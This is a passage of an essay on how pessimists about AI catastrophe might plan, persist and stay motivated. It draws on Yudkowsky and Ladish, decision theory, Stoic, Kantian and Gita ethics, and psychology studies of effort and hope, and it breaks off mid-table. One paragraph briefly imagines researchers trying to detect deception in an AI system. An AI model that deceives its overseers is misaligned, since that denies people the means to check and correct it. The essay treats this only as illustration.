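Yudkowsky had held up Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman objected that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project multiplied probabilities like this all the time. The method works if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, but another commenter pointed out how hard it is to imagine being surprised several times and to adjust far enough. A planner can at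 least write down the assumptions and ask how likely each would be if the earlier ones turned out true. Yudkowsky's questioner does not do this, because someone who has decided to treat an assumption as true no longer assigns it a probability.

### Why promising plans disappoint

A plan that doesn't rely on convenient but unlikely assumptions may still look much better than it is. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb for complicated and untested domains is to give a plan perhaps a 50% chance in practice if it seems to him sure to work in theory, and 0% if it seems to have a 40% chance. He expects alignment to be like building rockets or securing computers, but worse, because people can't fully test their methods before they have to rely on them.

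This is a large correction in log odds. If "sure to work" means 99%, falling to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds of the 40% plan by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, which is close to Yudkowsky's 0% but still seven times what the dull project adds. He gave no data for the rule. Rounding such plans down to zero also loses the small differences that log odds were meant to preserve.

Even careful planners with no bias should also expect disappointment, for a statistical reason that James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value are correct on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The option that looks best is the one whose error happens to be most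 favorable. Its estimate will be 0.85 units on average, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, though it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in that paper's simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 units rather than 0.22, and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. Having more options increases the disappointment. With 30, it is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

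A desperate person may well consider 30 plans. If each would really add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, but their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking plan will seem to add about 2.1 points.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such plans usually are, and to give less weight to the noisier estimates. Suppose the true values of plans vary around 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both this variation and the errors follow normal distributions. If the errors have standard deviation s, the corrected value is

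0.1 + w × (estimate − 0.1), where w = 0.5²/(0.5² + s²).

A speculative plan with an estimate of 2.1 points and an s of 1 has a w of 0.2, so its corrected value is 0.5 points. A better-understood plan with an estimate of 0.8 points and an s of 0.25 has a w of 0.8 and a corrected value of 0.66 points. The correction ranks the speculative plan below the other, even though its original estimate was more than twice as high.

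If every estimate were equally noisy, correcting for the curse would shrink them all without changing their order, and the planner should still choose the plan that looked best. But the curse is a reason to distrust a scheme that looks brilliant and that nobody can check, especially if the planner found it after rejecting dozens of others.

### Playing to outs without inventing them

Ladish wanted people to keep a good card player's attitude without assuming that comforting but unlikely things are true. A good player who is losing knows that most draws lose, but keeps looking for an "out", a draw that would win. Ladish said explicitly that he was not telling people to bet on one clever scheme. He wrote that those who have no outs should look for some by searching for alignment methods that might work, finding very talented researchers, or working out policies that would give people more time.

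He distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to choose one and work on it, even if the others will probably go wrong. Suppose survival requires both a sound alignment method and an agreement among governments to wait for it. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of survival is 1%. A researcher who raises the chance of a sound method to 20% doubles the chance of survival to 2%, even if they don't believe the agreement will happen.

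The formula for g and h shows why this is legitimate. If every route to survival requires the agreement, then h is zero for every plan when there is no agreement, so the researcher gives up nothing by planning for the case in which the agreement happens. With a comfortable improbability, some other plan would still help if the assumption were false. The distinction is sound, but to use it a planner must know which steps every route requires, and people easily persuade themselves that their own project is one of those steps.

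Several commenters pointed out that a Magic player can often work out which cards would help, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. One warned readers not to assume that the ways they know of are a large share of the total. A drastic plan to buy time can look rational to someone who thinks there is no other hope, and they may think so only because they forgot to ask whether anyone else had a better idea.

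Another commenter said that one out may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player expects. In that case, almost any gamble on a particular card is worse than ordinary good play. A third commenter compared the most promising current work to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are.

The comparison with cards also fails if some defeats are worse than others. In most games any win is better than any loss, but in life even someone's best out may not be worth taking. As one commenter pointed out, a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the odds by two percentage points, but not if it improved them by 0.02 points.

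Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and admitted that he did not know of any. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would find one. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. He worried more about too few people looking for good plans than about too many adopting bad ones. His reply exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's advice too, since people who only wait for a surprise may have no plan ready when one comes. Both positions allow someone to work on a particular plan, as long as it doesn't damage other plans and the person keeps checking whether its assumptions still hold.

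### Committing to something that will probably fail

An honest estimate of the odds can make it hard to find anyone to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that most people seemed to need about a 70% chance of success to keep going through bad times. He thought they would have needed to believe in odds about ten times as high as those he started with to stick with projects like his, which included his work on alignment and a very popular Harry Potter fan novel. He asked whether any organisation had solved this problem without false beliefs or extraordinary charisma.

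One reader put the question to people who had managed products at technology companies. They agreed that they had to project near-certainty, but they did it honestly by choosing an intermediate goal that they would almost certainly reach, that was somewhat useful in itself, and that brought the team closer to the harder goal. For example, a group building a tool to inspect AI systems can sincerely expect to finish the tool, whatever its members think of humanity's chances.

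Another reader worried that needing high odds would distort what people tell each other. If an honest estimate makes people quit, even friends who think the project is worth attempting will hesitate to give one. A more sceptical reader suspected that some people who seem to lack motivation actually disagree that the project matters. They may find it easier to blame a lack of willpower than to say they were never convinced.

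In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), the philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks that some commitments call for more confidence than the evidence supports. He imagines someone who decides to quit smoking after reading that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed. This smoker has no reason to expect to do better, so believing in success would go against the evidence. But someone who says "I've decided to quit, but it is likely that I'll fail" does not seem to have made a serious decision, and would have little reason to move a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. Couples who marry knowing the divorce rate have the same problem.

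Marušić argues that deciding only to try does not solve the problem. If trying means refusing a cigarette when one badly wants it, the smoker will probably fail at that too. The decision has hardly any content if trying allows a cigarette whenever the urge is strong. A lower degree of belief doesn't help either, since someone who is 66% confident of staying married cannot sincerely promise to do so. He concludes that people should believe they will do what they have decided to do, as long as the decision is rational and doing it is up to them. He thinks they should base that belief on their reasons for acting, while an outsider, such as the smoker's doctor, should go by the statistics.

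This applies only to actions that are up to the agent, so it does not permit people to believe that their scheme for saving the world will work. *Grit* (Morton and Paul 2019) quotes a test from Marušić's later book, that something is up to people if they will not fail at it as long as they try and keep trying. A researcher may be able to promise five years of work on alignment and, on Marušić's view, believe that the promise will be kept. But nobody can make alignment succeed simply by continuing to try, so the researcher should still judge its chances by the ordinary evidence.

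### How much evidence should end an effort

Morton and Paul argue that Marušić's condition excludes nearly every case that calls for grit. A student starting a doctorate does not know whether continued effort will be enough, but can sincerely commit to finishing while thinking that the chances are fairly low. The student only has to believe that success is possible. The remaining question is how much bad news should make a committed person give up.

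They start from the claim that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Reasonable people differ in how much evidence they require before they change their minds, and accuracy alone does not always determine the right amount. Within the range that accuracy allows, people may choose a standard that serves their goals. Someone committed to a difficult goal has reason to demand stronger evidence than a bystander, because a brief loss of confidence could end an effort that might have succeeded. For example, a student who is still choosing a subject can drop English after one disastrous paper, but a student who has already committed to physics should need more than one bad exam before giving it up.

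The committed student should still let the bad exam affect how they work, and should keep counting it as evidence, so that after enough further failures their confidence falls sharply. The higher standard also doesn't apply to evidence that someone already had. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in ten minutes cannot decide to become a world-class runner and then dismiss those results. On this account, a researcher who has joined an unlikely project may persist through some setbacks, but may not discard the original reasons for thinking it unlikely.

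Morton and Paul also criticise what they call keeping two sets of books, which means believing that failure is likely while planning as if success were likely. They compare it to accepting that a ladder is sound while believing that it isn't. Their objection applies only when the person has other good options, and they allow a possible exception when the stakes of being right are even higher than the stakes of being wrong. The philosopher Jacob Ross has argued that people have some reason to act on theories that make their choices matter more, even if those theories are less probable. Someone trying to prevent human extinction might well qualify for the exception. If so, the case against comfortable improbabilities depends on the two reasons already given, that other plans may help if the assumption is false and that assumptions accumulate.

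In *No Grit Without Freedom*, a reply to Morton and Paul, Marušić (2022) objects that they neglect the importance of freedom and have trouble connecting how a person deliberates before a commitment with how that person deliberates afterwards. For example, a newcomer to a research group and a long-standing member could look at the same discouraging result, and the newcomer could reasonably decline to join while the member reasonably stayed. Morton and Paul can answer that the member has more to lose from quitting too early, but the group should then ask outsiders, rather than its own members, how likely it is to succeed.

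The right amount of persistence also depends on what a person would lose by failing. Morton and Paul give the example of a student from a poor family who refuses to drop a class, fails it and loses the funding for college. They suggest that people with so little to spare may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure even after they commit. Pessimists about AI who think that only a few years remain have similarly little time to spare, and a doomed project could use up most of it. That favours giving up projects readily while holding on to the goal, as MIRI's leaders did when they abandoned their main research programme in 2020.

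## Whether effort has value even if it fails

When MIRI's leaders abandoned that programme, its researchers had spent about three years on work that had largely failed. One possible defence of those years is that the work had some chance of succeeding and that this chance justified the effort. On this view effort has only instrumental value, or value as a means to something else. Another is that an honest attempt at an important problem is good in itself, which gives the effort intrinsic value. A more modest defence is that people do better work if they treat effort as valuable, whether or not it is.

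These defences of effort lead to different conclusions when success is unlikely. If effort matters only because it raises the chance of success, work that doesn't raise that chance is a waste. If effort is good in itself, people can be proud even of work that makes no difference to the outcome. And if valuing effort is only a useful habit, people should drop it once it stops leading them to better work.

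### Two ideas of dignity

Yudkowsky defines dignity purely instrumentally, in terms of log odds, so an action that leaves the odds unchanged earns none. A participant in a later forum discussion stressed that people earn dignity only for raising the odds, not for trying, and advised those whose work had no chance of helping to look for something better.

The word "dignity" appeals because it suggests that people can take pride in trying even if they fail. Yudkowsky wrote that if a company's managers were going to build a lethal AI anyway, it would be "a better look on our tombstone" if someone had heroically warned them. He told readers they could feel slightly prouder to die as part of a species in which somebody had understood the danger, and that anyone who earned humanity one point of dignity would personally die with a hundred. None of this follows from defining dignity as log odds of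 survival. If everyone is dead, nobody will read the tombstone, and an improvement in the odds that saved no one has no further use. The pride makes sense only if the attempt was worth something apart from its result. One commenter made this point more openly by quoting Isaac Asimov, who wrote that the good fight has its own values and that its certain defeat is irrelevant.

One of Yudkowsky's examples seems to fit both ideas. He imagined people working heroically to detect deception in an AI system. Their method might have worked, except that the newest system stored its numbers in a slightly different format and they had no time to adapt. In hindsight the effort had no chance, but it had a small one given what they knew at the start. Under the log-odds definition, their work can count as dignified if the odds used are those a well-informed person would have given beforehand, but a project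 whose own members knew it was hopeless cannot.

He defended MIRI's research partly on the same ground. Nobody had known in advance that the problems would be too hard, so somebody needed to try in case trying was all it took. He also wrote that it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough, which is a reason to be glad of the attempt even after it has failed.

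### The archer who aims well

The best-known ancient defence of failed attempts comes from the Stoic philosophers, who held that virtue is the only real good. In Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (45 BC), the Roman senator Cato explains their view with the example of a man aiming an arrow or a spear at a target. The man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. He should select hitting the target, but not desire it as a good in itself. If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved his ultimate end.

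The Stoics wanted a good life to depend only on what a person controls. They thought it natural to prefer health to sickness, but health depends partly on luck, so they thought a good life consists in choosing well, whether or not one gets what one chose.

In the example, the value lies in the archer doing everything he can to aim straight, not in exertion itself. He falls short of that if he strains at the bow with his eyes shut, and he loses nothing if he aims perfectly without strain. He also needs a real target, because he can't aim well without trying to hit something.

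Plutarch, a Greek critic of the Stoics, argued that an archer does everything in his power to hit the target, and thought it absurd to say that he does it just to have done everything in his power. The Stoics could answer that the archer should aim to hit the target but be judged by how well he shoots. This is a reasonable way to judge someone in a contest. It is less convincing for a hunter whose children are starving, since he would much rather hit his prey with a poor shot than miss it with a good one.

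Cicero raises a related objection in the fourth book, where he answers Cato in his own voice. He thinks it is a mistake to treat honourable living as the whole of the good, and he considers Pyrrho the most mistaken because Pyrrho leaves nothing but virtue worth desiring. The Stoics do better because they admit that people have natural reasons to prefer some things, but they refuse to count those things as part of the good. If health is worth all the archer's care, it is strange to say that his life goes no better when he gets it.

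A strict Stoic would have to say the same about the survival of humanity. People who work on AI risk do so because they think extinction would be terrible, so few of them could accept that. They can still use the archer to judge a person's work, as long as they don't treat it as an account of everything that matters.

### Kant's jewel and Krishna's advice

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the only thing good without qualification is a good will, the will of someone who acts from duty. He wrote that even if such a person made the greatest effort and achieved nothing through bad luck, the good will would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself. Usefulness or fruitlessness, in his view, could neither add to that worth nor take it away. But he called the good will the highest good, not the only one, so a Kantian can admire someone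 who tries and fails to save a drowning person and still think that the death was a disaster.

Kant added in the same passage that a good will involves summoning every means within the person's power, which makes it more than a wish. Someone who wants humanity to survive but doesn't check whether their research could help has not met this condition. Kant also did not value effort for its own sake. He listed courage and perseverance among the qualities that can become extremely bad in someone whose will is not good, and he thought coolness made a scoundrel more dangerous.

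The Bhagavad Gita, an ancient Indian poem, gives similar advice to Arjuna, a warrior who refuses to fight a battle against his relatives and teachers. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him that he has a right only to act, never to the results. He should not act for the sake of those results, but he should not become attached to inaction either. Krishna asks him to remain the same in success and failure, and promises that no effort to act this way is lost.

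Arjuna must give up his personal stake in the result but still pay attention to what his actions do. Later in the poem, Krishna classes as deluded any action that someone begins without regard to its consequences, the loss and injury it may cause, or their own ability to carry it out. That rules out reading his teaching as permission to ignore results, as people sometimes do.

The Gita's reasons also depend on beliefs that a reader may not share. Arjuna must fight because it is the duty of his class, and his effort is never lost because it counts towards his spiritual liberation. His victory is also assured, since Krishna has already doomed the enemy and needs Arjuna only as his instrument. Without those beliefs, the poem still supports working without craving success, but it doesn't show that a hopeless battle is worth fighting.

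### Difficulty as something good

The philosopher Gwen Bradford comes closest to valuing effort as such. In *Achievement* (2015), she analyses an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, and she explains difficulty by the effort required. The person must also bring about the product competently, with enough understanding of how their actions lead to it. Winning a lottery is therefore not an achievement.

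Bradford explains why difficulty can make something better with a form of perfectionism, the theory that developing and exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. She counts both reason and the will among these capacities, and intense effort exercises the will. On this view, climbing a mountain or winning a hard game can be valuable even if the summit or the victory is worth nothing on its own.

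A failed attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe would not be an achievement by this definition, because it lacks the product. It could still have some of the value that achievements have, since the people involved would have exercised their will and reason. The same reasoning seems to give some value to a criminal's hard work, though the harm of the crime could easily outweigh it. Anyone who denies that the criminal's work has even this value has to add that effort must serve a good end to be valuable.

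A related worry is that people who reach a moral aim through a shortcut deserve less credit for it. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* argues that an aid that depends on a person's effort, rather than bypassing it, need not make the achievement any less their own. But credit is a minor concern when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. It would be much better news if alignment turned out to be easy, even though solving it would then be a smaller achievement.

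### Rewarding sacrifice instead of results

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, object that people who value effort for its own sake will reward visible sacrifice. Suppose one alignment researcher works 80 hours a week for three years on a method with a flaw that colleagues pointed out at the start, while another spends a week showing that the method can't work and then moves on. A group that admires effort may praise the first researcher more for having given up far more, although the second did more for humanity's chances.

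Visible sacrifice sometimes produces results of its own, as hunger strikers hope, but that defends sacrifice only for its effects. And if a group starts to honour exhaustion, people who want its respect have a reason to look exhausted.

Defenders of effort can reply that only sincere and competent trying counts. The archer and Kant's good will both meet this standard, and the researcher who ignored the flaw doesn't. The reply works, but it makes the intrinsic view much less distinctive. Someone trying sincerely and competently to save humanity will choose whatever seems most likely to save it, as a consequentialist would recommend. The two views then disagree mainly about luck. Suppose two equally careful teams choose equally promising projects, and only one succeeds. On the intrinsic view, both teams deserve the same credit for trying, while a strict consequentialist sees value only in the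 success.

If the reply is right, the value is also hard to observe, because funders and colleagues can count someone's hours and see that they are tired, but have to infer sincerity and competence. Several psychologists have studied how people use the evidence they can see.

### How people judge effort that adds nothing

*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 participants, covering paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising, and finds that people take displays of effort as a sign of moral character. One study described two factory workers, Justin and Mark, who each make about six widgets an hour. For both men, 96% of the widgets work, and the goods they produce are worth $23.04 an hour. Both work as quickly as they can, but Justin finds the job easy and Mark finds it hard. Participants therefore had no reason to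 think that Mark's work was better or that Justin was holding back.

Participants still rated Mark as the more moral of the two. They rated both men on "core goodness", which covers traits such as honesty, and on "value commitment", which covers traits such as dedication. Psychologists separate the two kinds of trait because dedication is good only in a good cause. A dedicated murderer, for example, is worse than a half-hearted one. Kant made the same point about perseverance.

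The researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the factory study, d was 0.42 for goodness and 0.76 for commitment. Three other studies by the team found effects of 0.60 in the United States, 0.71 in South Korea and 0.38 in France. Participants were also more likely to choose the harder-working person as a partner in a trust game, in which players gain by cooperating but risk betrayal.

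Celniker found the same pattern earlier in his thesis, *The Valorization of Effort*. In one of its two experiments, participants were willing to pay the worker who tried harder about $1,000 more a year for the same output. Neither their politics nor their belief in the Protestant work ethic changed the result. *A creative destruction approach to replication* (Tierney and colleagues, 2021) tested related ideas in several countries and contradicted the theory that Americans have a distinctive morality of work. *How do Chinese people evaluate “Tang-Ping” (lying flat) and effort-making* (Hsu, 2022) asked 210 people in China about imagined cases where effort could be expected to bring a high or a low return. They generally judged it morally right to make an effort and wrong to "lie flat", a popular term for opting out of striving.

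Two later projects repeated the test after reviewers had approved their plans. In *Is it Worth the Hustle?* (2025), Tissot and Roth translated the factory story for Germany and Mexico and analysed 682 responses. In *See me, judge me, pay me* (2025), Roth, Tissot and colleagues used American participants and two new stories, one about office work (859 responses) and one about caring for elderly parents (701 responses).

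| Study and setting | Effect on goodness (d) | Effect on commitment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Celniker and colleagues, factory work | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Tissot and Roth, factory work, Germany | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Tissot and Roth, factory work, Mexico | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Roth and colleagues, office work, US | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Roth and colleagues, care for parents, US | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The effect on paid work is real but smaller than the first studies suggested. In the office study, the person who found the work hard received an average goodness rating of 5.38 out of 7, and the one who found it easy received 5.18. Participants' age made almost no difference in Germany and Mexico, and the office workers' sex made none in the United States.

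The results for care are much weaker. Roth and colleagues suggest that people already think so well of anyone who looks after a parent that extra effort can hardly raise the rating. The researchers excluded 337 people who had not seen the struggling carer as making more effort. When they included these people, the effect on goodness disappeared, and participants judged the carer who found the work easy to be more committed. In the office study, including the excluded participants reduced both effects by more than a third.

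Although people admired the person who struggled, participants in all three countries rated that person as clearly less competent. Americans did not think the extra effort deserved more pay, and Mexicans thought the worker who found the task easy should earn slightly more. Celniker, who reviewed the German and Mexican study, called its findings on pay "a little perplexing", according to the review record in Fillon (2025), *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?* The Americans also said they would be happier if the partner assigned to them was the person who found the work easy. That may not contradict the trust game, since people may look for honesty when choosing whom to trust and for competence when a manager has assigned their partner.

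### Why the intuition does not settle the question

These experiments do not quite test failure, because Justin and Mark both succeed and Mark's extra effort adds nothing. Seven studies by Bigman and Tamir (2016), which Tissot and Roth describe, come closer. People gave more moral credit to someone who tried harder to do a good thing, such as returning a lost wallet, even if the attempt failed. They also judged bad actions more harshly when the person had put more effort into them, so the end mattered as well as the effort. In four further studies, Berry and Lucas (2022) found that credit stopped rising once the effort went beyond what people normally expect, for example when someone went back three days in a row to the place where they had found the wallet. Ordinary intuition therefore seems closer to the qualified view of effort than to admiration for unlimited sacrifice.

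Even a strong and universal intuition would not show that failed effort has intrinsic value. Participants were judging people, and someone can think that Mark has the better character without thinking that the world is better because his job is hard. The intuition can also be explained without assuming that it is true. Azim Shariff, one of Celniker's co-authors, told UBC Psychology that people constantly look for good partners to cooperate with. Someone who works hard at one thing has shown that they could work hard to help you, so it makes sense to think well of them. On this account, observers value effort as a sign of a good partner, and they would do so whether or not effort was also good in itself.

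Knowing where a belief came from doesn't prove it false, and a Kantian could say that people have evolved to notice something that really matters. But the Kantian then needs an independent argument that it matters, because we would expect the same survey results even if it didn't.

Shariff's account also supports the consequentialist objection. He thinks the habit is sensible when one person is judging another, but that across a society it leads people to overvalue jobs that display effort and to preserve hard work that creates little. He calls this a tax on everyone. He says that hard work can build character, but he encourages people to ask whether their own work produces anything of value.

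### How much the value of trying can affect a choice

Suppose that trying does have some intrinsic value, w. If a person's work adds Δp to the chance of success, and success is worth V, the total value of the work is

Δp × V + w.

In the earlier example of 10,000 people sharing one bit of progress, each person's share was worth about 800 lives in expectation. If one of them moved to a more gruelling project that adds half as much, the extra strain would have to be worth 400 lives to make up the difference, and hardly anyone would accept that it is. As long as the available projects differ noticeably in how much they help, the value of effort itself is too small to decide between them.

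If a project adds nothing to the chance of success, its only value is the intrinsic value of the effort. According to *Effort Provision in a Game of Luck*, standard economic theory predicts that nobody will exert effort in such a case, and consequentialist ethics gives little explanation of why anyone would. Someone who believes effort has intrinsic value can explain it, but still has trouble recommending the project. The same person could try just as sincerely to distribute bed nets against malaria, which would also have intrinsic value and would save children's lives. To prefer the hopeless project, they would have to say that trying becomes more valuable as the goal becomes more important, and that this extra value is worth more than those children's lives.

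The intrinsic view is more plausible as a way of judging work after it has ended. If MIRI's researchers chose their programme carefully and pursued it well while it still had a chance, they can be proud of those three years even though it failed, but their pride is not a reason for anyone to restart it.

Judging people by how they try has a better practical defence, because when success is very unlikely, results provide almost no evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose a careful group has a 0.2% chance of success and a careless group has a 0.1% chance. A funder who can't tell them apart starts with 50% confidence that a given group is careful. If the group fails, that confidence should drop only to about 49.97%. Funders who wait for success before giving credit will therefore learn almost nothing from most groups, so they have to look at how each group worked. Long hours and exhaustion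 are poor evidence of careful work. A funder can learn more by asking whether the group tested its shakiest assumption early, and what it did if the test went badly.

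## Hope, motivation and how hard to work

When the odds are very poor, even excellent work usually fails, so people can work for years without an encouraging result. Many stop because doubling a negligible chance seems to change nothing. Some keep going by persuading themselves that their own project will succeed. Others accept the odds but drive themselves with fear or guilt until they burn out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had deliberately burned himself out "to some degree" while survival looked about 50% likely.

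The people who have proposed remedies largely agree about what a pessimist should work on. They disagree about what keeps people working, and most of their evidence comes from their own experience.

### Replacing the goal or keeping it

Yudkowsky told readers to aim for dignity, which they could achieve even if humanity lost, and not to invest all their emotion in survival, which they would probably not get. His advice assumes that people need a goal they expect to reach and can come to care about a substitute for survival.

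The appeal to dignity worked for Ruby, who helps run LessWrong and reviewed other people's essays in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025). Dignity felt like something he really wanted, and he recognised a similar motive from his own life. When his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he would not later think of something else that might have helped. She was well five years later.

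AI_WAIFU complained that aiming for dignity amounts emotionally to giving up, which is an objection to how the words affect people, however they are defined. Ladish had the same trouble with the phrase "dying with dignity". When he searched the web for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he preferred the image of a card player who keeps trying to win until the game is over. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. Ruby doubted that many people could be motivated by something they gave very low odds. He suspected that those who could would really be aiming to play their outs as well as possible, which is the same as aiming for dignity.

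Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that the substitute goal makes people worse at finding plans. In his example, a person's mother is starving inside a well-secured vault. Someone who wants to make a dignified attempt to open the door may settle for that, but someone who wants to get her out will keep looking for a way, even knowing that the door will probably stay shut. Turner quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky warned that anyone who only wants to try for a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and be satisfied. Even a sympathetic short summary of the "Death With Dignity" post compares this change of goal to "Trying to Try".

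Ruby replied that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. He is right by definition, since a feeble plan adds little to the log odds of survival and so earns little dignity. But Turner was talking about what people do in practice, and some research supports him. In a 2002 review of 35 years of research, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reported that people with specific, difficult goals consistently do better than people told to do their best. The effect depends on commitment, however, and people commit less to goals they think they cannot reach.

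Few people will commit to saving the world if they think it is impossible. Earning dignity is not a specific goal, because nobody can measure how much a month's work adds to humanity's log odds of survival. An intermediate goal, like those the product managers chose, avoids both problems if it is difficult but achievable.

### Whether feelings should match the situation

Soares suggested in 2015 that people can keep the goal and change how they feel about it. He described a "grim-o-meter" that many people try to match to the state of the world, like a film detective who grows grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger increases. He thought a gauge with perhaps twelve settings could not represent a planet of billions of people, and that an accurate one might stay at its maximum for years. He advised people to set the gauge by the work in front of them, becoming grim when they need to concentrate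 and relaxing when they can rest. He thought someone could look at the worst facts in the world, feel resolve, and then enjoy a picnic.

This advice assumes that people can adjust their feelings without changing their beliefs. Turner made the same assumption when he wrote that people don't have to believe in a rosy future to feel strong and healthy. Ladish said he had detached his own gauge because it wasn't helping him.

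Ruby assumes less control in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), where he compares his situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affects him and everyone else too. He thinks it is legitimate to feel better by correcting a mistaken belief or improving the situation, but not by adopting a more pleasant belief or habitually looking away. His method draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful emotions while they pursue what they value. He accepts the emotion without accepting the state of the world, and carries on with meals, music and time with his daughter while he feels it.

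A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials in 2015 and found that the therapy helped patients more than control conditions did, and about as much as established treatments. Those patients had problems such as anxiety, depression and addiction, so the trials are only indirect evidence about people who expect human extinction.

Soares's picnic is fine by Ruby's test, which accepts putting feelings aside for a while but rejects trying to avoid them altogether. Ruby considered a similar case when he discussed an essay by a writer named Sarah, who moves between a "Fast World", where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a "Slow World", where there will always be another day. Sarah admits that the Slow World is a form of denial but finds it unbearable to live in the Fast World all the time.

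In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes what keeps him sane. He finds it a cliché for a character to go mad as the world ends, he refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself, and he simply decides to stay sane. He thinks people do some foolish things under stress partly because they expect to. He compares his decision to a trick he uses to get up in the morning, which is to picture himself leaving the bed and let the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up.

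Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy these methods, and he says medication is probably a better answer when the cause is medical. The commenter Kaj Sotala argued that avoiding obvious madness isn't enough, because someone whose sense of meaning depended on leaving a mark on the world may no longer know what a sane life would look like. One reply proposed staying still and dying quietly as a base plan, to be replaced by anything better, but this leaves the reader with the hard part of finding a better plan.

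Rob Bensinger thought that different attitudes suit different people. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He advised people to try several attitudes, keep whichever works, and be very choosy about advice. This fits the evidence, since each writer mainly reports what worked for one person. Ruby had sensibly argued in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) that whatever people choose should keep them in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable.

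### Hope at long odds

Ladish also wrote that he was "not down with the death of hope", and that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up each morning. Ruby refuses to take hope from having a chance, which he guesses might be 3% or 5%. They may disagree as much about what hope is as about whether to have it.

On the standard account, which the philosophers R. S. Downie and J. P. Day developed in the 1960s, a person hopes for something if they want it and believe that it is possible but not certain. A person can therefore hope for something that has a one in a hundred chance without overestimating the odds. But wanting something and believing it possible are not enough for hope. Two people may want humanity to survive just as strongly and both put the chance at 1%, while one is hopeful and the other is in despair. The account cannot explain this difference, because their desires and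 beliefs are the same.

Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2013) describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who have joined an early trial of a drug that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both want to be cured and understand the odds. Bess says that the hope of being the exception keeps her going, while Alan joined mainly to help future patients.

Several philosophers have tried to identify what the standard account leaves out:

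- Luc Bovens (1999) adds mental imaging, the time that hopeful people spend picturing what they want. But people in despair can also picture it constantly, and feel worse for doing so.
- Philip Pettit (2004) thinks that people with substantial hope resolve to act as if success were more likely than they believe, so that they don't lose heart at every piece of bad news. This resembles the two sets of books that Morton and Paul criticise, and it could easily lead a pessimist to adopt comfortable improbabilities.
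- Ariel Meirav (2009) suggests that hopeful people see whatever decides the matter beyond their own control, such as nature, fate or God, as being on the side of the good. Yudkowsky, who expects most surprises to make things harder, could not hope in this way.
- Jack Kwong (2019) requires a hopeful person to see a way in which the outcome could come about. A card player who knows which draw would win meets this condition, but someone who is still searching for an out might not.

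Martin argues that hopeful and despairing people treat the same probability differently. Bess regards a chance of less than 1% as good enough to justify imagining a cure, making plans that involve one and taking comfort in the thought, though she can still write a will. Someone in despair accepts the same figure but considers it too low for any of that. The figure should be based on evidence, but whether it is good enough is a practical judgement, and Martin thinks hope can be rational if it serves a person's ends.

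On this account, a person can hope without overestimating the odds. People still looking for a way humanity might win can also hope, because a small chance of success can motivate them before they find one. In practice, though, someone who pictures success every morning may begin to expect it.

Despair can distort judgement too. Ruby is tempted to raise his p(doom) because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and bad news hurts less when he has no hope to lose. He adds that depression seems to make all predictions gloomier. One check would be to ask a hopeful researcher and a despairing colleague to forecast next year's progress in alignment. If they have seen the same evidence and would accept the same bets, hope has probably not affected their forecasts.

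### Frightening and hopeful messages

Campaigners such as MIRI also need to motivate strangers. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the entrepreneur and researcher Spencer Greenberg, describes fear as an alarm for short bursts of drastic action. She says people cannot live with that fear productively for months or years, and that guilt is not a great source of productivity either. Experiments on climate messages partly test what fear can do.

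*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. One intervention presented facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. A more hopeful one described successful collective action.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
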